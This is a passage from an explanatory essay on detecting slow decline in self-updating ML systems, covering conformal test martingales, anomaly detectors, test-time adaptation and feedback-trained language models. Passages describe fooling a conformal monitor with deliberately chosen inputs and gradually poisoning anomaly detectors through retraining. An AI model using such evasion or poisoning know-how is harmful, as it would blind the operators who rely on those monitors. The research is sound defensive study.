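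Ville's theorem limits false alarms but does not guarantee how fast the test detects a real change, and that speed depends heavily on the score. In a second set of trials with the same wines, half the runs had raised an alarm by the 29th red wine when the score was the distance to the nearest wine in the training data. When the score was the random forest's prediction error, half had done so by the 70th red wine, or by the 222nd if the score ignored whether the error was positive or negative. With another kind of model and the sign again ignored, half had done so by the 720th, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm in 1,000 red wines.

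In one run the capital stopped growing around observation 2,000. Vovk and colleagues comment that the red wines had become "a new normal". Each new score is ranked against all earlier ones, and by then about 900 of the 2,000 scores came from red wines. The test therefore has its own moving baseline, which adapts more slowly over time because each new score is only one among n. When a signal changes at a steady rate, the average of all its values so far trails it by half the total change, so the gap keeps growing instead of settling at s/α. The test adapts more readily to a decline that has levelled off than to one that continues. But if developers keep retraining the model that supplies the predictions, the prediction errors stay small throughout the decline, leaving little to bet on.

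### Changes that leave the bet with nothing to win

Some changes leave the ranks exactly as evenly spread as before. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs such a change from two bell-shaped variables, x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. For example, x could be how ill patients are on arrival at a hospital and y how long they stay. The score is the true probability density of y given x, which is the best possible score for prediction. This density depends only on how far y is from 0.5x.

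When the averages of x and y both moved from 0 to 2, the average gap between y and 0.5x rose from 0 to 1, and the capital passed 10²⁵⁵. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, the old and new data formed two separate clusters, but the average gap stayed at 0 and the capital drifted down. The same happens whenever the average of y moves by exactly half as much as the average of x.

Predictions are as reliable and precise after this shift as before. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that the forecaster is now wrong about the world only in ways that don't affect its predictions. Those errors would matter to the hospital, where patients now arrive far sicker and stay far longer.

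It is unclear how rare such cases are. A random shift in the two averages has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, but a pure covariate shift of the averages always does, because the line is the set of shifts that leave the relation between x and y unchanged. Shifts that land close to the line are also hard to detect. If the average of y had moved to 10.1 instead of 10, the mean squared gap would have risen by only 1.3 percent, and detecting that rise at three standard errors would take about 100,000 observations. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open when exact blind spots exist, and thinks they may be rare or impossible for scores based on flexible models such as neural networks. Adding a score that measures distance from the old average exposes the shift in this example.

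Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, generalises the result. Any fixed score reduces an observation to a single number. If the observations are independent and the scores have the same distribution before and after a change, no bet on the ranks can detect it. The difference between the old environment P and the new one T then splits into two parts:

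D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q*) + D(Q*‖T)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the average evidence one observation provides for telling two distributions apart. Q* is the new environment reweighted so that its scores match the old ones. D(Q*‖T) measures the difference between the two sets of scores, which a bet can exploit. D(P‖Q*) covers differences between observations with the same score, and it stays hidden.

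Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrated the hidden part with a simple classifier that recognised 92.6 percent of handwritten digits. The score was the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter on which the classifier was about equally confident. The capital behaved as it had before, even though the stream no longer contained any digits. An ordinary stream of letters triggered the test quickly, so evading it required choosing the letters deliberately, which an attacker who knows which score the test uses could do.

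The ratio of an observation's probability in the new environment to its probability in the old one keeps all the information the observation contains about which of the two it came from. To use this score, the developer has to know in advance what the new environment will look like, and the score is only guaranteed to work for that change.

### Real declines usually leave a trace

Arguably, these are worst cases, and real declines nearly always change the inputs somehow. In the workshop, the share of low readings fell from 60 to 42 percent, a change that any monitor with a fixed reference would detect.

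Garg and colleagues' own results support this. Along with their impossibility proof, they present a method that works well in practice. It finds the confidence level below which the share of old examples equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new examples below that level as the estimated new error rate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates of accuracy were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but it still made large errors when the new data came from populations missing from the training data. On the stream of selected letters, it would estimate an accuracy of about 93 percent because the confidences match, although a classifier that knows only digits gets every letter wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem with methods that check whether several predictions agree,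 since agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

A trace also doesn't show what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a faulty step in the data pipeline fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The researchers simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

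| What happened | Assuming no change | Assuming users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was excellent when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, or when the two causes occurred together, its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues propose having the pipeline record whether each match succeeded, information that the model's inputs lack.

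Error estimates can be more reliable in restricted settings. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a radar detector's outputs with a reference mix of labels. When that reference was the mix in the training data, the quality of the error estimates did not clearly depend on how far the detector's guesses had drifted. The fixed reference helped here, but presumably it only helps while the true mix stays close to the training mix.

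So the objection is right that a monitor can detect a change, at least with a fixed reference and a suitable score. But this doesn't help an operator decide what the change was. A trace of slow decline is also useful only if the monitor hasn't already absorbed it into its baseline.

### When every label is available

Now suppose labels are free and instant. Two towns each have a model that predicts how many days a letter will take, and developers retrain both models every month. In both towns, letters that used to take three days now take five. In one town, the postal operator has switched to a cheaper schedule after consulting its customers, who rarely send anything urgent. In the other, the sorting machines are breaking down. The addresses, delivery times and model errors are identical in both towns, so developers cannot tell from this data which postal service is failing.

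No method that uses only these data can flag one town and not the other, because the same input gives the same output. This argument is simpler than Garg and colleagues' and stronger, since it holds even with perfect labels. Labels were enough in the workshop because everyone agrees that a worn bearing is worse than a sound one, but the label "five days" does not imply that anything is better or worse.

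Postal regulators face this problem in practice. In *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lowered Royal Mail's target for Second Class letters arriving within three working days from 98.5 to 95 percent. Letter volumes had more than halved since 2011, and Ofcom had found that people cared more about price and reliability than about speed. Three months later, Ofcom (2025) fined Royal Mail £21 million, partly because only 92.5 percent of Second Class mail had arrived on time in 2024/25, when the target was still 98.5. If 96 percent arrived on time in a given year, Royal Mail would meet the new target, though the same result would have missed the old one.

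An outside standard can move too. According to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Postal Service Implements Nationwide Changes to Mail Service* (2025), the US Postal Service's standard for a letter from Tulsa to New York went from three days to four in 2021 and has since gone to five. A letter that takes five days would have been two days late under the original standard but now counts as on time. The Postal Service also cut its on-time targets for several kinds of mail from above 90 percent to as low as 80. Anyone tracking only the share of mail that arrives on time could miss the slowdown, because the definition of "on time" has changed too. A deliberate change is also not necessarily a legitimate one. The Commission warned that the plan would hurt rural communities and would probably save less than the Postal Service expected, though whose view should prevail is a separate question.

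A model's accuracy can't show whether its environment has declined either, because a model can fit a worse environment perfectly, as the bearing detector did. In *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026), EconoTimes reports that 87.2 percent of Second Class mail arrived within three working days, down from 91.4 percent a quarter earlier. A retrained model might predict those delays well, but the decline would appear only when somebody compared the figure with an earlier one or with Ofcom's target. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can even lead doctors to decisions that harm a group of patients and still predict well, because the patients' worse outcomes don't contradict its predictions.

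Quality engineers have long kept the two matters apart. A process is *stable* if it behaves as it did before, and *capable* if its output meets the customer's specification. Leavengood and Reeb (2015), in *Process Capability Analysis*, give the example of wood whose moisture content is stable at 10 percent, plus or minus 5, when the customer asked for 6 percent, plus or minus 1. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines an index for this:

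C_pk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ]

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, and μ and σ are the process average and standard deviation. An index below 1 means too much of the output falls outside the limits.

Updating the process average, μ, does not hide a decline from the capability index, because the index compares μ with fixed limits set by the customer. In Leavengood and Reeb's main example, a fictional maker of wooden handles has moisture limits of 4 and 8 percent, an average of 6.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.12. The process is stable, but its index is 0.45, and about one handle in ten is out of specification. If the average crept up to 7.5 percent over several years, a control chart that was re-centred every month might never raise an alarm. The index, however, would fall to 0.15, and about a third of the handles would be out of specification.

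## Experiments on detectors and classifiers that update themselves without labels

To try to keep a moving baseline from absorbing wear, an engineer can count the alarms that each new batch of data sets off and let the detector learn from the batch only if there were few. This needs no labels, and a broken machine should set off many alarms. Researchers have tried the rule on gas turbines. Others have updated detectors on data from computer logs, a particle detector and a water plant, and image classifiers on very long streams of pictures.

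### Learning only from quiet data

Michau and Fink (2019) worked with a year of readings from 112 gas turbines, taken every five minutes, in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*. Twelve of the turbines had suffered damage to a stator vane, a fixed blade that steers air through the compressor. For each of the twelve, they trained a neural network on the first two months of readings to learn what normal looked like. They then ran the network on the following months, two weeks at a time. If the share of readings that raised an alarm stayed below a ratio *r*, they added those two weeks to the training data and retrained the network. Otherwise they discarded them.

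Michau and Fink count a detector as valid if it catches the fault and raises false alarms on less than 15 percent of healthy readings. Without updates, the detector was valid on 4 of the 12 turbines. With the alarm-gated updates, it was valid on 7, with almost no false alarms on those. On 4 others it raised false alarms on 73 to 90 percent of healthy readings, and on the remaining turbine it missed the fault.

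Michau and Fink suspect that this all-or-nothing pattern comes from the large *r* they had to use. A sudden change of operating regime probably contributes too. The first fortnight in the new regime sets off many alarms, so the rule discards it. The detector therefore learns nothing from that fortnight, and the next one also sets off many alarms and is discarded. This would explain why the false alarms persisted, but not why three of the four turbines had more of them with updating than without it. Lowering *r* makes this repeated discarding more common. The updates did noticeably better than the two-month detector only when *r* was above 15 percent, which Michau and Fink consider unsatisfactory for real use.

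A slow decline, however, passes the check easily. Suppose the detector monitors one signal and raises an alarm when a reading is three standard deviations of noise (3σ) above the average of the last eight weeks. If the signal climbs by 0.1σ a week, it will be about 0.5σ above that average during the next fortnight, because the middle of the fortnight comes five weeks after the middle of the eight-week window. About 0.6 percent of readings then cross the alarm line, far below 15 percent. The fortnight therefore joins the baseline, as does every later one, even though the signal rises by about 5σ in a year.

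At *r* = 15 percent, the check would reject only climbs faster than about 0.39σ a week, or 20σ a year. Lowering *r* to 1 percent reduces the limit to about 7σ a year. This limit is another form of the s/α ceiling for running averages. Michau and Fink tried both a sliding two-month window like this one and a training set that keeps all its old data, and the results were very similar. If all the old data is kept, slow wear would widen the range of readings that count as normal until it included both the healthy machine and the worn one.

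So the rule can reject a sudden harmless change and accept a slow harmful one. The turbine study doesn't show how often it accepts slow harmful changes, because Michau and Fink excluded the month before each fault from the scoring. They reasonably did this because a fault may follow earlier deterioration, and nobody knew when that had begun. But absorption would matter most during that month. Vane damage also often happens suddenly, when a loose part strikes the blades.

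Two methods that never updated did better than the gated one. A network trained once on nine months of data was valid on 8 of the 12 turbines, but an operator would have to wait most of a year to use it. The best method was valid on 10. It trained on two months of data from the monitored turbine and a year of data from a healthy turbine elsewhere, after aligning the two sets of readings. Because it learned about unfamiliar operating conditions from another machine, later wear on the monitored turbine could not alter its baseline.

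### Letting people check the samples first

The alternative to counting alarms is to have a person inspect new data, as in OWAD, a system built by Han and colleagues. OWAD tests whether the distribution of the detector's outputs has changed. If it has, OWAD picks the few new samples that best account for the change and passes them to an analyst, who removes any real anomalies. The detector then trains on the rest, with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most for old data that are still valid.

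One experiment on 214 days of supercomputer logs updated a detector once and then tested it on three successive periods. In the first period, the update cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. In the third, the detector raised 6,585 false alarms without the update and 2,519 with it, while the numbers of missed anomalies were similar, at 39 and 35.

A rival method, adapted from the malware detection system TRANSCENDENT, had the same labelling budget. In the first period it cut false alarms almost as far, to 1,508, but missed anomalies rose from 135 to 552. An operator who saw only the alarms would have thought the two updates equally good.

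Han and colleagues then ran OWAD on the control-system logs of a Chinese power-grid company for 18 weeks. On one of the three devices they report, false alarms grew from 45 in the first week to 1,678 in the last because the number of users and their file transfers had changed. Updating the detector in week nine would have kept the last week's figure to 154. On another device, a system update had changed the order in which services started, and updating the detector cut false alarms from 3,103 to 98. Nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained, so Han and colleagues could count only false alarms, a measure on which a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored even better.

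On the third device, false alarms rose from 14 to 79, but the test found no significant shift (p = 0.257), so OWAD left the detector unchanged. That may have been right, since 79 alarms in a week is still few compared with the other devices. But it means that the check on whether to involve a person can fail to trigger when conditions change.

### Clean data from a particle detector

Equipment at the Large Hadron Collider works in intense radiation and slowly degrades. Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring*, worked with one part of it, a calorimeter that measures the energy of particles. The calorimeter produces a map of how many hits each of its cells recorded in about 23 seconds. A network learns to reconstruct normal maps. For each cell, the monitor then asks how far the network's error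 is from that cell's usual error:

Z = |sum of errors over T maps − T · μ| / (√T · σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cell's error on clean data. To test the monitor, Julson and colleagues picked a random cell and multiplied its count by a factor, such as 0 for a dead cell or 0.8 for one that had lost a fifth of its signal.

A model trained on one run from 2018 did very well on held-out data from the same run. Across the full set of runs from 2018 and 2022, it missed 45 percent of the dead cells and 75 percent of the cells at 0.8, and it raised false alarms on 7.9 percent of clean maps. Julson and colleagues then recalculated μ and σ for each new run without changing the network. Misses fell to 0.3 percent for dead cells and 13.7 percent for cells at 0.8, and false alarms fell to 0.7 percent. Adding networks trained on recent runs reduced misses at 0.8 to 10.9 percent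 but slightly increased false alarms.

Over the later 2018 runs, the old model missed more anomalies and raised fewer false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest-scoring cell scores well above the second highest. When the whole calorimeter has shifted, many cells score high and none stands out.

These are the best before-and-after figures of any study here, but they depend on help from outside the detector, because μ and σ came from data that the experiment's quality team had certified as fit for physics. Every simulated fault was a departure from the *current* run. Suppose instead that a cell gradually lost a fifth of its signal between 2018 and 2022. If the certified data included that cell, its steady error would go into the new μ, and its Z would return to about zero. The test would not count this as a miss, because it has no record of the cell's earlier readings.

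A similar case had already occurred in 2018, when a section covering about 40 degrees of the calorimeter lost power and recorded nothing. The quality team still certified that year's data because they were good enough for physics despite the gap. A network trained on those maps learns that an empty section is normal. The physicists knew about the gap and had recorded it, but the network did not contain that information.

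### A water plant where fewer alarms came with poor detection

On the SWaT water-treatment testbed, where Shi and colleagues found such high false-alarm rates, a detector gave more false alarms after a repair. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained the detector on recordings from 2015 and set its threshold to give false alarms on 0.1 percent of normal ten-second intervals. On normal data from 2017, the rate rose to around 1 percent, or three to four false alarms an hour.

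They tried resetting the 2015 model's threshold using the 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on the 2017 data. Both repairs kept the false-alarm rate down on recordings from 2019, but with either one, the detector for the plant's physical sensors no longer detected attacks effectively. A second detector, which used network traffic, caught only two of six attacks.

These results are not enough to show that updating caused the detectors to miss attacks. The 2019 recordings contain only a handful of attacks in a few hours, and even in 2015 the detectors had caught only about half of 41 attacks. Koistinen and colleagues think that the plant's configuration may have changed between 2015 and 2019, which would make a new threshold the wrong remedy. Still, an operator who judged the two repairs by their false alarms would have considered both successful.

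The scoring rule also deserves a look, because it contains a moving baseline that is easy to overlook. The detector gives every interval an anomaly score *s*, and raises an alarm on the increase since the previous interval:

c(t) = max(0, s(t) − s(t−1))

This worked well for sudden attacks. It caught 20 of the 41 attacks in 2015, while a fixed limit on the score itself caught 15, and it raised fewer false alarms. The model and the threshold are fixed, but the baseline moves because each score is compared with one from ten seconds earlier. A score that climbs a little at every step can therefore become very large without raising an alarm. Koistinen and colleagues state that the rule is less sensitive to slow shifts.

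The table sets these results side by side. "Before" is the detector without an update, facing data that have changed.

| System | What the update used | False alarms, before and after | Missed anomalies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer logs, first period | Samples checked by people | 2,404 → 1,491 | 135 → 120 |
| Power-grid device with growing use | Samples checked by people | 1,678 → 154 | Not measured |
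| Particle detector | Data certified as clean | 7.9% → 0.7% | 45–75% → 0.3–14% |
| Water plant, physical sensors | Normal recordings from 2017 | About 1% → about 0.1% | Attacks poorly detected afterwards |

False alarms fell in every row, which is the purpose of updating. In the rows where the researchers could also show fewer misses, a person or an institution had vouched for the new data. Four rows are too few to establish a rule. Vouching for the data also isn't sufficient, since the water plant's normal recordings came from a controlled testbed.

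Attackers can also exploit retraining by gradually shifting the training data. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) found that even small attacks of this type could undermine an otherwise successful detector of unusual network traffic. How easily a baseline shifts depends partly on the type of detector. A 2020 study of industrial control systems found that detectors based on autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct normal data, were harder to shift.

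### Training a model on its own guesses

Anomaly detectors at least compare new data with something. In test-time adaptation, a classifier often has only its own predictions to learn from. The standard method is *entropy minimisation*, which trains the model to be more confident in whatever it already believes. For a batch of B images and C possible classes, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, give the quantity to minimise as:

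L = −(1/B) · Σ over images · Σ over classes of p · log p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a class. The formula does not use the true label. If the model gives 60 percent to "cat" and 40 percent to "dog", the image contributes 0.67. At 90 and 10 percent it contributes 0.33, so training pushes the model toward the more confident prediction.

If a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and p is the probability it gives "cat", then the log-odds z = log(p / (1 − p)) are positive when it favours "cat" and negative when it favours "dog". The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p · (1 − p), so a small training step that reduces entropy moves z further from zero, making the classifier more confident in its guess whether that guess is right or wrong.

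Training a model to be more confident in its own guesses often works, because a decent model is right more often than wrong and uses the same weights for every image. TENT, the best-known version of this method, adjusts only the scale and shift of the network's normalisation layers. If most guesses in a foggy batch are right, making the model more confident in them all adapts those layers to fog, which also corrects some of the wrong ones.

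The same sharing can make errors compound. Suppose that under heavy noise the model labels too many images "cat". The update strengthens the settings that led to those guesses, so the model labels even more of the next batch "cat" and then updates on those guesses too. The formula doesn't penalize this, since a model that labels every image "cat" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. In the end state, which researchers call *collapse*, the model puts nearly all images into a few classes, with high confidence and low accuracy. Anyone monitoring its confidence would see an improvement, which is one reason statisticians have proposed separate risk monitors for adapted models.

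### Very long streams and resets

By 2022 researchers were testing adaptation on streams in which conditions keep changing. Press and colleagues argued in 2023 that the standard tests were still unsuitable for judging whether a model stays stable over long periods. They built a benchmark designed to provoke collapse and, to counter this, proposed restoring all the original weights at fixed intervals.

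Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, used that benchmark to study when to reset a network and how much of it to reset. The benchmark uses images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and adds artificial corruptions such as noise or blur. Each corruption fades out as the next fades in, and the benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of images that a standard network classified correctly. ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that leaves out unreliable samples, and ROID also keeps blending the current weights with the original ones.

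| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, resets when collapse threatens | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, resets when collapse threatens | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

On the hard stream, adapting with ETA was worse than not adapting at all. The adapting model predicted a range of classes at first, but the range abruptly narrowed until the model no longer predicted any of the ten classes that Lim and colleagues were tracking. Resets prevented this, and well-timed partial resets worked better than scheduled full ones. The best combination still misclassified nearly four in five hard images.

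Recurring conditions lowered accuracy in one test and raised it in another, so repetition alone doesn't ruin a model. When ETA cycled through four image styles twenty times, its accuracy fell from 41.2 percent on the first visit to 34.2 percent on the last, close to the original model's 32.5 percent. With four severe corruptions instead of the image styles, its accuracy rose from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

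To decide when a reset is needed, Lim and colleagues compare each batch's predictions with a moving baseline. They average the model's raw outputs over the batch, convert the result into one set of class probabilities, and calculate how concentrated these are. The measure runs from about −6.9, when the predictions spread evenly over 1,000 classes, to 0, when they all fall in one. The baseline is a running average of past concentration, and a reset follows as soon as the current value exceeds it.

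The running average mostly doesn't hide slow collapse here, although by the earlier arithmetic it should. A steadily rising value always stays above its own lagging average. This gap didn't trigger the bearing detector because its alarm threshold was set well above the baseline to keep out noise. Lim and colleagues use no such margin. They start the average high to prevent resets during a warm-up period, and after that almost any rise triggers one.

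The method triggers many unnecessary resets, but they do little harm. When Lim and colleagues lowered the starting threshold so that more of them occurred, accuracy improved. A classifier loses only a little of what it recently learned in each reset, and a partial reset leaves the layers nearest the input unchanged. The same approach would not work for a wind farm, because each false alarm there sends out an engineer.

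The trigger also cannot distinguish a change in the model from a change in the world. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that without labels, skewed predictions may mean that the model is collapsing or that the stream really is full of one class. This ambiguity hardly affects accuracy on their benchmarks, because a reset helps in both cases. It would matter more if the method were applied to a classifier that sorts bearings into sound and worn. As more bearings wore out, a correct model would predict "worn" more often, its predictions would become more concentrated, and the method would reset it. If the skew persisted, the running average would rise to match it, and neither response would alert anyone that the bearings were getting worse.

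### Why one study found no collapse

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reported much less alarming results. They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images in ten classes, with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Across all 75 combinations, TENT's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. TENT did slightly worse in six combinations, all mild changes such as extra brightness, where there was little to correct.

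They then ran 256 batches in a row without a reset, cycling through six corruptions at the highest severity. There was no collapse. When Gaussian noise came back after 160 batches of other corruptions, TENT's accuracy on it had risen from 74.4 to 76.4 percent. Its accuracy on motion blur had barely changed.

Of the three methods in that study, only TENT provides useful evidence on collapse, because the other two had little chance of collapsing. One only recalculates normalisation statistics from each batch and keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. The other, a reimplementation of EATA, filters out so many samples that its accuracy differed from the first method's by an average of only 0.09 points.

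The obvious difference is stream length. Lim and colleagues track accuracy for up to 110,000 batches, more than 400 times the length of the 256-batch run. Press and colleagues' remedy typically resets every 1,000 batches, so it would not have reset even once in the shorter run. A slow build-up of errors could easily go unnoticed over so few batches.

But length can't be the whole explanation, because in Lim and colleagues' table ETA stays well above the original model on the easy stream and collapses on the hard one. The difference seems to depend on how often the model is right when it starts learning from its own guesses. The original model classified 56 percent of the CIFAR pictures correctly at the highest severity, averaged over all 15 corruptions, but only 1.3 percent of the pictures in the hard ImageNet stream. A model therefore has far more correct guesses to learn from on the CIFAR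 pictures.

The outcome also depends on the method. On the same hard stream, without resets, ETA ended at 0.3 percent and ROID at 12.5 percent. An intermediate test strings together 15 corruptions of ImageNet at the highest severity, 750,000 images in all. The original model gets 18 percent of them right, while ETA reached 43.6 percent. TENT was stable for 256 batches of small pictures, but Lim and colleagues note that it collapses on this longer and harder test.

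The two studies are therefore compatible. Most plausibly, difficulty determines whether errors compound, the method determines how strongly they do, and the length of the stream determines whether the effect becomes visible. This is partly a guess, since the studies also used different networks and image sets that differ in size and number of classes. Running TENT on the CIFAR stream for tens of thousands of batches would help settle the question. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams among the things they did not test.

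### Corruptions that do not get steadily worse

All these image experiments have an advantage over field data because the researchers control the stream, know every correct answer, and run an identical model without adaptation alongside. If the adapting model does worse than the frozen one, adaptation is the cause. The experiments can therefore show that a model can become much less accurate by learning from its own output.

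These experiments are much less informative about a world that is getting worse. In the benchmark with changing corruptions, one type of corruption replaces another while the level of difficulty stays the same. In the CIFAR stream, every batch is at the highest severity from the start. The correct labels also never change, because a blurred picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. A model succeeds if it keeps predicting those labels, so the experiments treat all the corruption as legitimate change.

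Outside a benchmark, the blur might come from dirt building up on a camera. Guha Majumdar and Saha's results by severity suggest how much adaptation would reduce the resulting drop in accuracy. From the mildest corruption to the worst, the original model's accuracy falls from 86.9 to 56.5 percent, a loss of 30.4 points. With TENT it falls from 90.9 to 81.4 percent, a loss of 9.5 points. Adaptation therefore removes more than two thirds of the drop that might have prompted somebody to clean the lens. Most users benefit from this, at least until the dirt is thick enough to hide details that adaptation can't recover.

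That comparison is only a rough guide, because each combination of corruption and severity began with a fresh copy of the model. A direct test would be easy to build from the same pictures. Researchers would attach the same monitor to an adapting model and a frozen one, raise the severity slightly every few hundred batches, and record how severe the corruption was when each monitor first raised an alarm.

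## Experiments on language models that learn from their users

People can tell a feedback-trained assistant that it is wrong, which ought to make it safer than an image classifier that adapts without labels by learning from its own guesses. But people miss mistakes, don't report some of those they notice, and can get used to worse work.

Assistants like Cursor's Composer learn in a loop. Users' reactions shape the next version, which determines what users see next. The baseline of what people accept can move because the assistant's work changes or because their expectations do. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes such a loop across a society, in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs. It predicts that people's views will become less diverse and may settle on falsehoods, but notes that nobody has yet established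 a mechanism.

### What reactions can teach

Users' reactions contain useful information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on about 14,000 real conversations without ratings. For example, a user might ask for a yes or no, get a full sentence, and complain. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been. The superfluous words become less likely, and training then lowers their probability in future answers, when the model has no complaint to read.

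AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. A small Qwen3 model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 percent on this benchmark, and a larger one improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. The small model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts, but other abilities mostly held steady or improved.

This experiment had no feedback loop, however. The logged users had been talking to older OpenAI models, so the models in training never affected the reactions they learned from. To find out whether the gains last, researchers would have to repeat the cycle of collecting reactions and training on them many times.

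### Nightly lessons for up to a year

Kongsilp did this with the small system described earlier, which trains each night on the attempts that a judge accepts. The study covers 127 simulated lives, or separate runs. Most lasted 14 days, and some lasted as long as a year. In most runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Kongsilp scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on.

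The runs differed mainly in how the judge chose the lessons. One judge used the true outcome, which no deployed assistant would have. In other runs the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's words. Kongsilp also built a separate reader, a small language model that is given the user's request and reaction but never the result. Its weights stay frozen during a run. The table gives average scores for the runs with a realistic or plain simulated user.

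| What chose the lessons | Score after 14 days | Score later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no training | 14 | Not measured |
| True outcome | 62–64 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 15–23 | 5 after a year |
| Second version of the reader | 23 | Not measured |
| Third version of the reader | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then lost nearly everything it had gained. It never recovered over a year, and three of the five year-long runs ended at zero. Kongsilp tried four designs for the trainable part of the model, some meant to protect old learning, and none stopped the decline. The one year-long run that used the true outcome as a fixed reference stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

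The five runs with the second version of the reader averaged 23, but two reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night. In one failed attempt, the shopper had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction its top score, so the model learned from the attempt. In each of the three collapsed runs, the model had learned on the first night from one to three attempts in which the shopper politely gave up.

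These runs collapsed so quickly partly because the model mainly had to learn to press the buy button, which accounted for nearly all the improvement in successful runs. Before training, the model completed a purchase in only 19 percent of the test tasks, and the collapsed models bought something in about 4 percent. A model that rarely buys produces few successes to learn from, while polite users keep thanking it for trying. In these three runs, 96 to 100 percent of what the model learned came from failed attempts.

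Kongsilp's third reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if so. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 percent of those in which users gave up or complained politely for success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth had learned from one reaction in which the user gave up on the first night, and its score fell to zero.

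The four good runs then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Their lessons were still clean, with no more than a tenth coming from failed attempts, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when lessons were selected on the basis of the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible explanation, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test that explanation directly.

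### Customers who cannot see the failure

A better reader doesn't help when the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp also ran the system on a customer-service benchmark, where a simulated customer talks to the model but can't see the database the model is supposed to change. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said everything was perfect. The reader correctly understood that the customer was satisfied, so the system learned from the conversation.

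On this benchmark, 80 percent of the lessons the reader chose were failures of this kind, for which the customer had thanked the model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from them fell from completing 23 percent of the test tasks to 4 percent in 30 days. Bad lessons caused only part of that fall, because the same model fell to 13 percent even when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got better at airline tasks while getting worse at the others. The clearest comparison is therefore on airline tasks, where the model ended at 35 percent after learning from true successes and at 2 percent after learning from failures that customers had thanked it for.

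Freezing the reader kept its standard from drifting during a run, but the standard was still only as good as the customers' knowledge.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose learning from less of what users say. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into parts. A correction that any valid answer would have to satisfy changes the model's default behaviour, while an optional refinement, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, applies only where it fits. SLIFT learns nothing from parts that give no reliable direction, such as an unrelated request. These would presumably include "Thanks for trying", so the system wouldn't learn from polite messages sent by users who have given up. But a customer who can't see a failure won't correct it, so the model would keep making the same mistake.

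### How far bad lessons explain the collapses

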